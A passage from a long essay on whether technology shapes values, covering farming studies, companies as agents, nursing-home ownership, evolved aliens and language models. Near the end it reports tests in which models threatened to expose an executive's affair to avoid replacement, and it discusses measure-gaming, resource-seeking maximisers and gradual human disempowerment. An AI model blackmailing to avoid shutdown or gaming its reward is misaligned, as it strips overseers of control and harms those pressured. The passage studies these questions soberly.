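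The main weakness is that the 234 farmers came from only two farms. Any difference between the farms besides the crop, such as a better school or a more domineering manager, would affect everyone who lived there. If ordinary differences between farms, unrelated to crops, accounted for 5% of the variation in people's answers, two wheat farms would differ as much as these two did on the money task about three times in ten. All three tasks came out as the theory predicted, which helps, but one unusual manager could have affected all three. The researchers also recruited volunteers through the farms' local leaders and did not register their plans in advance.

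If the effect is real, growing rice must have changed the habits and opinions of the farmers themselves or of the children they brought up. Morris thinks one way values spread is by communities replacing their rivals, but that could not have caused the difference here, because neither farm conquered or outgrew the other and both had the same rules about profits.

### Values that technology does not explain

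Surveys only partly support the idea that technology closely determines values. If it did, societies with similar economies should have similar values, and societies' values should converge as their economies become more alike.

The sociologists Ronald Inglehart and Wayne Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, compared 65 societies containing about three-quarters of the world's people. Industrial societies were less religious and less deferential to authority than farming ones, and societies where most people worked in services put more emphasis on tolerance and self-expression. This is roughly what Morris would expect. But income and types of work could not explain all the differences between Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox and Confucian societies, or between formerly communist countries and the rest. The United States was far more traditional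 than its economy would suggest.

Inglehart and Baker found that German Catholics' values were closer to those of German Protestants than to those of Catholics in other countries, so the religious differences don't depend mainly on what people believe now. A church seems to have influenced a whole society's schools, laws and customs, which then affected everybody. Economic change moved these societies' values in similar directions, but from different starting points, so their values still differed.

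Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev's *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) analysed surveys of about 400,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Over those four decades, mobile phones and the internet spread to nearly every country, and much of Asia industrialised. Yet countries' values grew further apart, most of all on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries moved away from the rest.

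This counts against the idea that shared technology produces shared values, but does not refute it. Countries with similar incomes tended to have similar values throughout the period. If tolerance grows fastest in countries that are already rich, a worldwide boom could make countries' values diverge for a while before the others catch up. The surveys do rule out a quick and automatic effect, in which countries take on Western values soon after adopting Western technology.

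Some important influences on values may not have been technological. Jonathan Schulz, Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2019), in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, argue that much of the West's individualism began with medieval rules about marriage. The Western Church forbade people to marry their cousins, and eventually more distant relatives too. Over the centuries this broke up the large clans that people had relied on, so they had to deal more with strangers. Populations that spent longer under the Western Church are now more individualistic, less conformist and more trusting of strangers. The pattern appears between countries, between regions of Europe, and among children of immigrants who grew up in the same European country.

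Medieval farmers in western and eastern Europe both used ploughs and grew similar cereals, so a difference in technology is not an obvious explanation. But Conley and Kelly's warning about neighbouring places applies here too, because the lands of the Western Church adjoin one another. It would be unfair to dismiss the plough study on those grounds while accepting the marriage study as evidence against the influence of technology.

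Technology and kinship may also work together. Southern China has more family clans than the north, and Talhelm and Dong suspect that rice villages created institutions that magnified the crop's original effect. The state rice farm had no such clans around it, and it differed from the wheat farm on the rabbit task by only 28% as much as southern China differed from northern China. If they are right, most of the apparent influence of rice comes from institutions, some of which exist because of rice, and these could continue to shape people's values after rice farming ended.

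### How much, and how quickly

The measured effects are small. The plough explains between 3 and 11% of the differences between countries in women's work and power, and the crop explains about 2 or 3% of the differences between individual farmers in Ningxia. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because individuals vary for many personal reasons that cancel out in national averages.

Studies of the plough and of rice farming could still underestimate technology's effect on values. They compare kinds of farming, while Morris's theory is mainly about much larger changes, from foraging to farming and from farming to fossil fuels. Everyone in a comparison of rice with wheat already lives in a settled society with landowners, taxes and a state. If farming created those things, its influence would be the same for both groups and the comparison would miss it. We have no comparably good study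 of the larger changes.

The evidence on how quickly technology changes values is mixed. The state farms suggest that a difference can appear within a lifetime, but it doesn't depend on what someone did last year. A water shortage forces the rice farm to rotate its crops, and about 38% of its participants had grown no rice that season, but this made no detectable difference to their answers. The evidence from American daughters of immigrants suggests that old values can also last for generations after the work that produced them has ended.

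Yet some values and habits have changed much faster than this. Alesina and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of American women aged 35 to 44 in the labour force rose from 25% in 1950 to 46% in 1970. This 21-point rise in twenty years is well above the 12-point gap between plough-using countries and the rest, and nobody could have predicted it from how Americans' ancestors farmed alone. Newer technologies such as contraception may have contributed, but so did changes in law and politics, and their effects are hard to separate.

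So the first step of the analogy with civilisations holds in a weak form. Technology has probably shifted some human values, especially about who should do which work and how to treat outsiders. But the studies do not support strict determinism, and a forecast of a society's values based on its technology alone would often be wrong.

Researchers could look for better evidence on other state farms, which the Chinese government founded all over the country. If it assigned people to them as carelessly as it did in Ningxia, researchers could compare many farms instead of two. Suppose again that ordinary differences between farms account for 5% of the variation in people's answers. About ten rice farms and ten wheat farms, with fifty people tested on each, should be enough to detect an effect as large as the one in Ningxia.

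A planned experiment would be slower but could test a bigger change. A government bringing electricity or irrigation to hundreds of villages can't reach them all at once, so it could draw lots to decide which come first. Researchers could record people's values before the work began and return every few years. They would also need to measure income, since a village might become more tolerant because it got richer rather than because people worked differently. Running the experiment for sixty years would be difficult, because the villages at the back of the queue would not want to wait that long.

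## Do companies and states show what artificial minds would want?

A village takes years to adopt a new technology, and its values may take decades to follow. Companies allow the opposite test, in which the goal changes and the technology does not. A company can get a new goal on the day someone buys it, while its buildings, machines and most of its staff stay the same. Some writers also think that companies and states are already artificial agents, so companies may resemble artificial minds more closely than villages do.

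### Agents made of people

In 1651 Thomas Hobbes called the state an artificial man. In *The Handover*, the political scientist David Runciman describes states and companies as robots that people began to build a few hundred years ago, which can do far more than any individual and need never die. A government goes on repaying loans long after the ministers who took them out are dead, and it acts on tax records and censuses that no one person could read. Runciman doesn't think the resemblance is complete, and a Kirkus review of the book quotes him as calling companies and states "both like and unlike AIs".

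The philosopher Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an agent more exactly, as something that has beliefs about how things are, has goals for how it would like them to be, and can act on its beliefs to pursue its goals. A person who wants tea, thinks there is some in the kitchen and goes there meets this definition. So does a company with a profit target, a sales forecast and the means to open a shop. The pedestrians on a street don't meet it as a group, because treating them as one agent explains nothing about where they go. List thinks a group of strikers doesn't either, even though they act together.

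He takes company goals literally because economists and political scientists need them to explain what firms and states do. We believe in gravity for a similar reason. He also calls group agents a special case of AI, in which the hardware is social instead of electronic. If he is right, neurons, chips and organised people can all support an agent with goals, though it doesn't follow that each can support every goal.

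List also notes that a group can hold an attitude that none of its members shares. Suppose a drug company launches a drug only if it is safe, effective and cheap to make, and each of its three directors thinks the new drug fails a different one of these conditions. If they vote on each condition separately, each passes by two votes to one, so the company concludes that it should launch the drug even though every director thinks it should not.

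| | Safe? | Effective? | Cheap to make? | Launch it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on each condition in turn, all three pass by two votes to one, and the rule commits the company to a launch that every director opposes. If they vote on the launch itself, they all reject it. So a company's decisions can depend on its architecture even when its members and their opinions stay the same. But the launch is only a means to the company's aim of selling good drugs cheaply, and that aim didn't come from the voting procedure. Somebody had to write it into the rule.

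### "Slow AIs"

In December 2017 two science-fiction writers argued that people who fear goal-driven machines are really describing companies. One of them, Ted Chiang, begins *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) with Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that covers the whole Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that such a machine could solve problems no human could, yet never consider whether its actions were sensible. Then he decided that companies already behave this way. The people who run them can consider this, but the market doesn't reward them for it. He thinks technology billionaires expect an AI to stop at nothing because that was how they built their own businesses.

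Charles Stross calls companies "slow AIs" in his talk *Dude you broke the Future*. According to Boing Boing (2017), he thinks companies show what happens when people build machines that put one kind of growth above every moral consideration. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* adds that he wants us to use the history of companies as a template for thinking about AI.

Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepts much of the comparison, agreeing that companies and future superintelligences both pursue a goal without sharing the human values they know about. Facebook "knows" that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, because it consists of people who know this, but it has no incentive to act on it. Alexander objects to the conclusion that fears of AI are therefore absurd. He compares it to arguing that fusion power is impossible because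 fusion power plants would resemble stars.

Some of Alexander's readers replied that Chiang was writing about capitalism and didn't need to show that AI was safe. That is true of most of the essay, but Chiang also suggests that fears of AI reflect technologists' own attitudes and that the threat isn't real. Alexander is right that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. A billionaire may fear ruthless machines because he is ruthless himself, and the machines may still turn out to be ruthless.

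Chiang's example is also a problem for his own view that a superintelligent AI ought to see the folly of endless strawberry fields. Every manager in a company can ask whether market share is worth having, and the company may pursue it anyway. Müller and Cannon wondered why a machine that could reflect on its goal would not reconsider it. One possible answer, based on how companies behave, is that the part that reflects on the goal may not be the part that decides whether to pursue it.

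Companies are poor evidence about minds much more intelligent than ours, however. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains that companies greatly outperform individuals only at jobs that many people can share. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone. But in 2010, a company the size of Microsoft would have played Go little better than the best player on its staff. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat "the World", a large number of people choosing their moves together.

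A company also thinks no faster than its staff, and it can't redesign their brains. According to Arbital, corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and companies often seem strategically stupider than their own chief executives. Companies provide some evidence about which goals an agent of roughly human intelligence can have, but very little about whether those goals would survive a great increase in intelligence.

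### Technologies that only look like agents

Another objection to the comparison is that neither institutions nor AI models are agents. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare language models with print, markets and bureaucracies. A price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and nobody thinks a price has desires. A language model similarly condenses a vast amount of human writing. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training. People imagine an agent because they find agents easier to think about than large impersonal systems.

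List could agree that markets lack intentions, because they have no board and no common plan. The disagreement is about organised bodies such as bureaucracies. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, deny that these bodies have anything we could reasonably call intentions. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, also asks whether group agents really exist.

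Farrell and colleagues say that large models simply sample and generate text and images, though they allow that some future AI might be an agent. Their description fits a model that only answers questions, but it fits less well the systems that developers now build from these models, which can work on a task for hours, keep track of their progress and change their plans when something fails. Such a system nearly meets List's definition. It might still have no lasting aim of its own and, like an employee, take up each new goal because somebody assigned it.

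### Goals for pay

Armstrong's argument for orthogonality uses only the relation between an employer and an employee, so it doesn't require companies to be agents. He observes that the things people do as a means to something else vary far more than the things they want for their own sake. His examples include people who walk dogs, assemble cars, put sharks into tanks, write long emotional press releases they don't agree with, or organise the logistics of genocide. Many of them want little more than the salary.

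He proposes combining the employer and employee into one algorithm, as he did with the gunman and victim, but with pay in place of threats. The employer part measures progress towards some goal G and rewards the employee part for it. The money can be a number that one part sends to the other.

Real companies show that such an arrangement can work, but also that some goals make it harder to find staff. A firm whose purpose disgusts people has to offer higher wages or choose from fewer applicants, even if the work itself is easy, so something like strong orthogonality is false of companies. This difficulty disappears inside a program, because sending a large number is no harder than sending a small one. The company is therefore weaker evidence for Armstrong's thesis than the algorithm would be if somebody built it.

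Measurement is a problem for both. Armstrong requires only that the employer part can measure its goal, but employees often learn to satisfy the measure and neglect the goal. Call centre staff who are paid by the call, for example, will keep their calls short. A clever employee part might likewise find ways to raise its reward that did nothing for G, and the combined system would then pursue whatever the employer part measured. Orthogonality would survive, because a capable system would still have a strange goal, but the designer would have lost the ability to choose that goal.

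Armstrong offers another example for readers who think that all minds above some level of intelligence must come to want the same things. They could imagine a society of closely linked AIs, each just below that level. The society could pursue any goal its builders chose, and it might be far more capable than any of its members.

Whether Armstrong's example works depends on what kind of thinking leads minds to converge. If finding the moral truth is like designing an airliner, the members could divide up the work, and the society might discover what none of them could alone. If it is like finding a brilliant move at Go, the society would probably miss it. But then it would also miss brilliant moves in business, war and science, and might not count as a superintelligence. The example is most convincing for a society that, roughly like a large company, is superb at engineering and mediocre at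 strategy.

### The same beds under a new owner

A change of ownership is the closest thing to an experiment on an institution's goals. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to patients when private equity firms bought American nursing homes. A sale changes who controls a home but doesn't in itself bring in new medicine or equipment. Private equity firms buy businesses with investors' money and heavy borrowing, and usually hope to sell them at a profit within a few years. Their share of skilled nursing facilities rose from less than 1% in 2005 to 9% in 2015, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021).

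Gupta and colleagues compared how each home changed after private equity bought it with how homes that private equity had not bought changed over the same period. They did this because the buyers might have picked homes that already differed from the rest, which would distort a simple comparison of death rates. Suppose that deaths per 1,000 patients rise from 100 to 108 at a home after its sale, and from 100 to 102 at the other homes. They would attribute six of the eight additional deaths to the sale and the other two to whatever affected every home.

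Knowledge at Wharton reports that private equity homes also tend to admit people with lower health risks, probably because they are cheaper or more profitable to look after. This could make a dangerous home look safe. To account for this, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) used the distance to each home in *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, an earlier version of the study. People often choose a home close by, and how far someone lives from a private equity home should have little to do with how ill she is. If death rates vary with distance, the cause is therefore more likely to be the homes than the patients.

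The published estimate is that private equity ownership raised mortality by 11%. If 100 of 1,000 patients would have died under another owner, 111 would die under private equity. *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?* had put the increase at 10%, which implied 20,150 extra deaths over twelve years. The published estimate strictly applies only to patients whose choice of nursing home depended on distance. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the harm fell on a subset of patients.

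Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards both declined. According to the study's figures, cited by the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, a campaign group, management fees rose by 7.7% after a purchase, lease payments by 75% and interest payments by about 325%. Going to one of these homes also made patients 50% more likely to take antipsychotic drugs, which doctors discourage for the elderly. The drop in nurse staffing may partly explain the increase.

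This gives limited support to the idea that goals are independent of technology, because the same means could serve different priorities. Someone who knew everything about a home's beds, drugs and equipment, but not who owned it, would have missed something that affected how many patients died.

But the owners' priorities did not differ very much. Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) explains that so many American nursing homes are run for profit that the researchers could compare private equity with other profit-seeking owners. That makes the result more striking, but it also means that both kinds of owner wanted money and differed mainly in how hard or how quickly they pursued it. A better test would follow homes that passed from a profit-seeking owner to a charity, or the other way round, since those owners' goals would be further apart.

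The extra deaths were not anyone's goal either. An institution can do great harm that nobody in it intends. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but it would make no sense to say the company aimed to sink its ship. Likewise, the higher death rate at the nursing homes shows that the owners' priorities had different effects, but we have to infer the priorities themselves from the fees and the staffing.

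It's also unclear whose goal changed. A home may be more like a tool that passed from one owner to another than like a mind with a goal. If so, the study resembles the easiest of Armstrong's cases, an AI whose goal sits in a separate part that someone can replace. The study would then be weak evidence about a mind whose goals are spread throughout its machinery, as they may be in a neural network.

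### The people inside

All companies and states so far have been made up of human beings. Institutions are organised in very different ways, from monasteries to armies, but their members all want food, safety and the respect of other people. If institutions show a narrower range of goals than the orthogonality thesis allows, that may be because of the people in them, and an artificial mind might not have the same limit.

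People restrain institutions partly out of self-interest. An executive may turn down a profitable crime because she would go to prison for it. Arbital gives the example of a company that has a rival's chief executive murdered. The company might gain, but the people who took the greatest legal risks would not receive all of the benefit. Even tobacco companies, which have sometimes behaved like psychopaths towards outsiders, consist of people who would object to being turned into paperclips.

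Members also bring in values that their institution does not require. A nurse may stay past the end of her shift because a patient is frightened, or report her employer to an inspector. In Manila in 1986, President Marcos sent soldiers against a rebellion, but they would not fire on the crowds blocking their way, and within days he had fled the country. The chain of command was intact and the weapons worked, but the state depended on soldiers who were no longer willing to serve its goal.

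List points out that group agents depend on people in a way that AI systems may not. A company consists of people, so it can't act unless some of them do. People usually design an AI and switch it on, but after that it may need little or no help from them. The values of an AI's makers can influence it only through what they built, whereas a company's employees can refuse an order when they receive it.

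### If the people go

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions serve human interests in large part because they depend on people. Voters and customers influence them directly. Institutions also need people to do their work, pay their taxes and fight their wars, so even a government that holds no elections has reason to keep its population reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. As AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken. People could lose control through a long series of decisions that each seemed sensible, without any machine rebelling.

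Kulveit and colleagues expect that if people lose influence in one area, they will lose it in others. Companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to change the law, and a government that no longer depended on taxing those workers would have less reason to resist. AI could also produce a growing share of the stories and arguments from which people learn what to want. Competition would further reduce human influence, since an institution that kept people on for their own sake would bear costs that its rivals avoided. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could permanently lose control over the future as a result.

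Their prediction is the reverse of the nursing-home case, in which the owner changed and the technology stayed much the same. A home might instead keep its owner and its profit target but replace its nurses with machines that follow instructions exactly. The owner may be no greedier than before, but nobody on the ward would stay late, complain to an inspector or resign. The home could treat its patients differently even though its official goal had not changed, because the nurses' values had helped determine its behaviour. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, technology can change what an institution serves by removing the people who disagreed with it.

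How much would change depends on what the machines are like. Developers could train them to refuse to neglect patients, and they might refuse more reliably than nurses who fear losing their jobs. But an owner who found this inconvenient could look for a more obedient model, so the machines' values would restrain the home only if developers refused to sell such a model or the law prohibited its use.

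Oil-rich states offer a rough historical comparison, because a government funded by oil has less need of its citizens' taxes. Many such governments are autocratic, as the argument implies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions can keep serving people whose money they no longer need, at least if those people already have some power over them. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, army and oil industry, so it has never faced the situation that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

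## What evolution suggests about alien minds and artificial ones

The nurses and soldiers who restrain institutions bring human fears and sympathies to work, and natural selection did much to produce those feelings. An intelligent alien would presumably have evolved too. If astronomers detected one and knew nothing else about it, not even what its body was made of or how its society got its energy, they would still know roughly what sort of process had produced it. That process is one of the three senses of "underlying technology", and they could try to infer the alien's values from it.

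### What an evolved mind would probably want

Bostrom uses this kind of inference to guess that an alien might care about food, air, temperature, injury, disease, offspring and the effort of moving about. A member of a social species might also be loyal to its own group, worry about its reputation and resent free-riders. An artificial mind could lack all these concerns and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

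He borrows a warning from Yudkowsky about guessing in too much detail. The covers of old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist seems to have assumed that anyone would find her attractive, but a giant insect with a different evolutionary history would have no reason to. If its species reproduced sexually, it would probably want to mate with another giant insect.

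The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum argues in Quanta Magazine's *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien* (2021) that natural selection must operate wherever complex life exists. Complex organisms must begin as simple ones, and they can become complex only if useful changes persist and harmful ones disappear. The basic items on Bostrom's list therefore probably apply to alien life too. On any planet, creatures that avoided injury would tend to leave more descendants than those that ignored it.

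The inference is weaker if the alien's species has redesigned itself, or if the astronomers have detected a machine that the species built. Such a machine would be an artificial mind, and it might share none of the concerns of its evolved makers.

### Evidence from one planet

Some biologists think we can predict much more about aliens because of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar features. Flight evolved four times on Earth, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, and all four use wings. Kershenbaum says this is because there are very few ways to move through air, and the same physics applies everywhere. In a less obvious case from his own research, a slowed-down recording of a dolphin's whistle sounded rather like a wolf's howl. Both animals need to send messages over long distances through surroundings that distort sound, and a varying pitch stays recognisable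 despite the distortion.

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris thinks that limbs, brains and intelligence are "almost guaranteed" on Earth-like planets, according to the University of Cambridge's *Map of life predicts ET so where is he*. Octopuses and humans evolved similar camera-like eyes separately. Octopuses play with each other, as do some birds, and leaf-cutter ants show something like disgust, which helps them avoid infection.

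Most of these examples concern abilities, not goals. A hawk and the pigeon it is chasing both use wings, but for different ends. Intelligent species could likewise all evolve eyes and language and still want different things. Play and disgust are more relevant, though an ant may avoid infection without feeling anything like human disgust.

Loyalty is harder to predict than the fear of injury, because much of the cooperation on Earth depends on how animals are related. The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave a simple rule for when selection favours helping a relative:

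r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and r measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings, r is 1/2. If an animal gives up one offspring so that its sibling can have three more, rb is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so the tendency to help will spread. For cousins, r is 1/8 and rb is 0.375, so it won't.

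Aliens that reproduced by splitting in two would have a relatedness (r) of 1 and might cooperate as closely as the cells of one body, while those whose young drifted away at birth might never meet a relative they could help. Kershenbaum admits that we don't know what aliens have instead of genes, so their social lives might be completely different from ours. They could still work together when both sides benefited, but their cooperation might be more like trade than family love.

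All the examples of convergence also come from one planet. *Paleontological Tests* (2007) points out that humans and dolphins, which both have large brains for their body size, shared about 3.5 billion years of history before their lineages separated. Human-like intelligence probably depends on having a head, and heads did not evolve repeatedly in unrelated lineages. If that shared history made large brains possible, the dolphin's intelligence tells us little about life that began elsewhere.

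Kershenbaum answers that the common ancestor of humans and octopuses was also the ancestor of nearly every other animal. Only a few of its descendants are intelligent, so they can't just have inherited their intelligence. He is right, but they may have inherited what they needed to develop it, such as neurons. An octopus's brain is made of neurons like ours, although it is organised very differently.

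Research on birds supports both sides. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes studies that compared developing brains in chickens, mice and geckos. The circuits that support complex thought in birds and mammals look alike in adults, but they form at different times, in different parts of the brain and from different types of cell. This suggests the two groups evolved them separately. But mice, chickens and humans also share some stretches of DNA that influence how these brain regions develop, so both groups built on some of the same genetic material.

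The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün says that a bird with a 10-gram brain can do much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. If "technology" means a mind's architecture, this is good evidence that different technologies can support similar abilities, but it is no evidence that crows and chimpanzees want the same things.

*Alternative Pathways in Astrobiology* concludes that only data on extraterrestrial life could settle how much of evolution is predictable. Until then, the safest predictions follow from natural selection itself, and they are not very specific. For example, Morris's foragers and farmers were all products of evolution, but they disagreed about whether anyone should be king. An alien who knew only that humans had evolved could guess that we like food, but not that some of us fast for religious reasons.

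### Why a thirsty animal looks for water

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, tries to explain why evolved creatures care about anything, and why he thinks language models are different. A thirsty animal will walk a long way to find water, while a river that dries up does nothing to refill itself. The animal has to keep rebuilding its body from food, water and air, or it dies. Biologists call this self-production "autopoiesis". Heylighen thinks the distinction between good and bad began with autopoiesis, with good meaning whatever helps the process continue.

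A species could come to avoid poisonous berries through natural selection alone, as the animals that ate them died, but this is slow and kills many animals. An animal that dislikes bitter tastes can spit the berry out. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms "vicarious selectors", because they stand in for natural selection by ruling out bad choices before those choices kill the animal. Even a bacterium has them, since it changes direction when the concentration of food falls. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn bush, and an animal with some imagination can avoid the bush in the first place.

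These signals can be wrong, as when a poisonous fruit tastes sweet. But selection removes animals that make the same mistake too often, and over time it has added many more checks. Heylighen stresses that these checks don't form a single utility function. For example, a hungry person eats whatever is there and remembers an hour later that she wanted to lose weight. Heylighen thinks this inconsistency is useful because each concern keeps the others from going to extremes.

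His account gives Bostrom's list a mechanism, which should apply to any alien that has to maintain itself, whatever its chemistry.

Language models don't rebuild themselves. If the electricity fails, a model stops, and the data centre's staff have to restore the supply. Developers and users also select models for usefulness, which Heylighen says produces the opposite of a selfish or dominant animal. If anything, models are too eager to please. He concludes that they have no drive to survive or gain power, and so no reason to exterminate us.

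Language models do, however, learn human values from human writing. Heylighen gives the example of a model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is". It will produce something like "morally wrong", because that is how people usually continue such sentences. He calls what models learn this way "acquired preferences", as opposed to the "inherent values" of living things.

He makes an exception for AI agents that can copy themselves. If the copies varied and survived by spreading rather than by being useful, they could evolve values that conflicted with ours and compete with us for electricity. On this point he agrees with those who think competition determines which goals survive.

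### Can a system own values it learned from text?

A model's preferences could be its own even though it learned them from people's writing, just as a child's honesty is her own even though she learned it from her parents.

But the writing contains every kind of value. Crime novels, histories and court reports are full of plans for murder and theft, although Heylighen says published texts seldom include them. A model that predicts such texts well must learn how murderers talk as well as how judges do. Similarly, an actor may know the lines of both Othello and Iago, but the director decides which part he plays.

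Heylighen observes that a model's answers to different prompts may seem to express inconsistent values, which he regards as flexibility, like that of the hungry dieter. But "values" here means lasting preferences, so a model has values of its own only if some of its preferences persist when a user prompts it to abandon them. Developers train models further to make preferences persist in this way, and researchers can measure how well the training works.

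Heylighen's argument also requires these acquired preferences to be too shallow to give a model desires of its own, yet strong enough to stop it from ever harming people in pursuit of another goal. Both may be true of the same system, but he offers little evidence for the second beyond how models complete sentences and answer moral dilemmas.

Heylighen's claim that models have no drive to survive also needs qualifying. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers managed a fictional company's email, and some threatened to expose an executive's affair to stop him from replacing them. They may have been protecting a task given in the prompt or continuing a familiar kind of story, and neither would require an evolved fear of death. But a model with an unfinished task can have the same reason to avoid being shut down as the coffee-fetching robot, so the lack of a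 survival instinct is less reassuring than Heylighen suggests.

Bostrom thinks software that can copy itself might care less about the survival of any one copy than about keeping its goal unchanged. An animal can't make a duplicate to carry on in its place, which is one reason to expect evolved aliens to be more attached to their bodies than artificial minds would be.

### Would a mind with an odd goal know what to ignore?

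Heylighen's main argument against the orthogonality thesis is that intelligence can't work without values, because a mind needs them to judge what is relevant. Someone crossing a road watches the cars and ignores the shapes of the clouds. If she had to examine each of the endless other facts she could consider, she would never cross. Philosophers and computer scientists call this the frame problem, though the name originally referred to a narrower puzzle in logic about how to state what an action leaves unchanged.

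In Heylighen's example, a chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. That is more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer written from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible versions, and no computer could score them all. Language models avoid this problem by considering only a few plausible next words at a time, and Heylighen says that human values help determine which words are plausible.

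Heylighen thinks that a paperclip maximiser trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would face an endless list of them, including hurricanes, termites, nesting birds and software bugs. Its remedies would also interact. For example, replacing wooden beams with metal ones would stop the termites but introduce rust. He also thinks a language model asked to design a paperclip factory would never get into this difficulty, and he puts the probability that it would suggest human flesh as a raw material at zero.

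He is right that a real mind must ignore nearly everything. No computer could run AIXI, the ideal agent that considers every possible program. But what is relevant depends on the goal. The price of steel matters to a paperclip maker, and rain matters to a farmer. Chess programs can't examine 10⁸⁸ sequences either, yet they beat the best human players. Some of them learned which moves to consider by playing against themselves, with winning as their only reward.

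Heylighen could answer that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, and that a single goal would be a much poorer guide outside it. That seems plausible. A mind that had to deal with weather, machinery and the law might need thousands of learned habits of attention, as people do. But those habits need not make it kind, just as a spider's skill at noticing what is relevant to catching flies does not make it kind. A maximiser could even learn from human writing what usually goes wrong in factories, and use that knowledge to make paperclips.

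The argument would also rule out too much. Nobody could list every possible obstacle to curing malaria, but researchers make progress by dealing with the most likely ones. A paperclip maximiser could do the same, and like the researchers, it wouldn't need the best possible plan. Even if an agent can't remove every obstacle, that is no reason to think it wouldn't seek more money, electricity or computing power whenever these seemed likely to help.

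A system that learns what is plausible from human examples can later depart from human judgment. The Go program AlphaGo learned first from games between people, then from playing against itself with a reward for winning. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it played a move that it estimated a human would choose about one time in 10,000. The move astonished the commentators, and AlphaGo won the game. Training a language model to succeed at tasks could likewise make it favour plans that few people would think of, including some that people would reject as wrong.

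The frame problem counts against a mind that has a goal but no sense of what is relevant, not against unusual goals in themselves. It better supports the obliqueness thesis, because what a mind has learned to notice may affect how it interprets its goal.

### Is there one scale of intelligence?

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that minds can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. If they are right, we can't put the octopus, the human, the alien and the machine in order of intelligence and then ask how their goals vary with their rank.

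Suppose a chatbot scores 95 out of 100 for working with text and 10 for handling objects, while a carpenter scores 60 and 90. If the two skills count equally, the carpenter wins by 75 to 52.5. If text counts for four-fifths of the total, the chatbot wins by 78 to 66. Facts about the chatbot and the carpenter don't determine which weighting is correct. Adding a dolphin to the comparison makes the problem worse, because we would also have to decide whether to count echolocation.

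Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, but even an octopus has to find food, move around and mate. They consider AI the strangest intelligence we have encountered, because it has a different architecture and none of the needs that evolution gave animals.

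AI systems can also make strange mistakes. Researchers can alter a picture too slightly for people to notice and cause an image classifier to confidently give it the wrong label. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the classifiers were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see. Some critics have taken these errors as proof that such systems understand nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which nobody regards as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

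Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument has limits. If one mind did better than another at nearly every task, it would score higher overall on almost any weighting of those tasks. They think this is unlikely while AI and human brains work so differently, but AI systems have often overcome weaknesses that people expected to last. A single scale can also be a useful summary if skills tend to improve together, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that it loses more information when skills correlate more weakly.

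If intelligence has no single scale, the orthogonality thesis would have to be reworded to say that more or less any *combination* of abilities could go with more or less any final goal. This version would have more exceptions, since a mind with no grasp of physical objects could hardly want paperclips, but a mind with a broad range of abilities could still have a very odd goal. The convergence thesis has a bigger problem, because it relies on the idea that "enough" intelligence leads to moral truth. A mind could far surpass us in mathematics, engineering and persuasion and still lack whatever ability moral insight requires.

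Chilson and Schwitzgebel also distinguish between acting like us and thinking like us. A mind can do one without the other, which matters when we try to work out what it wants. We can be fairly sure that an octopus wants crabs, even though it can't tell us. A language model can discuss its wishes in fluent English, but it learned to do so from people describing theirs, so what it says may not reflect what it wants.

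## What decides the values of today's language models?

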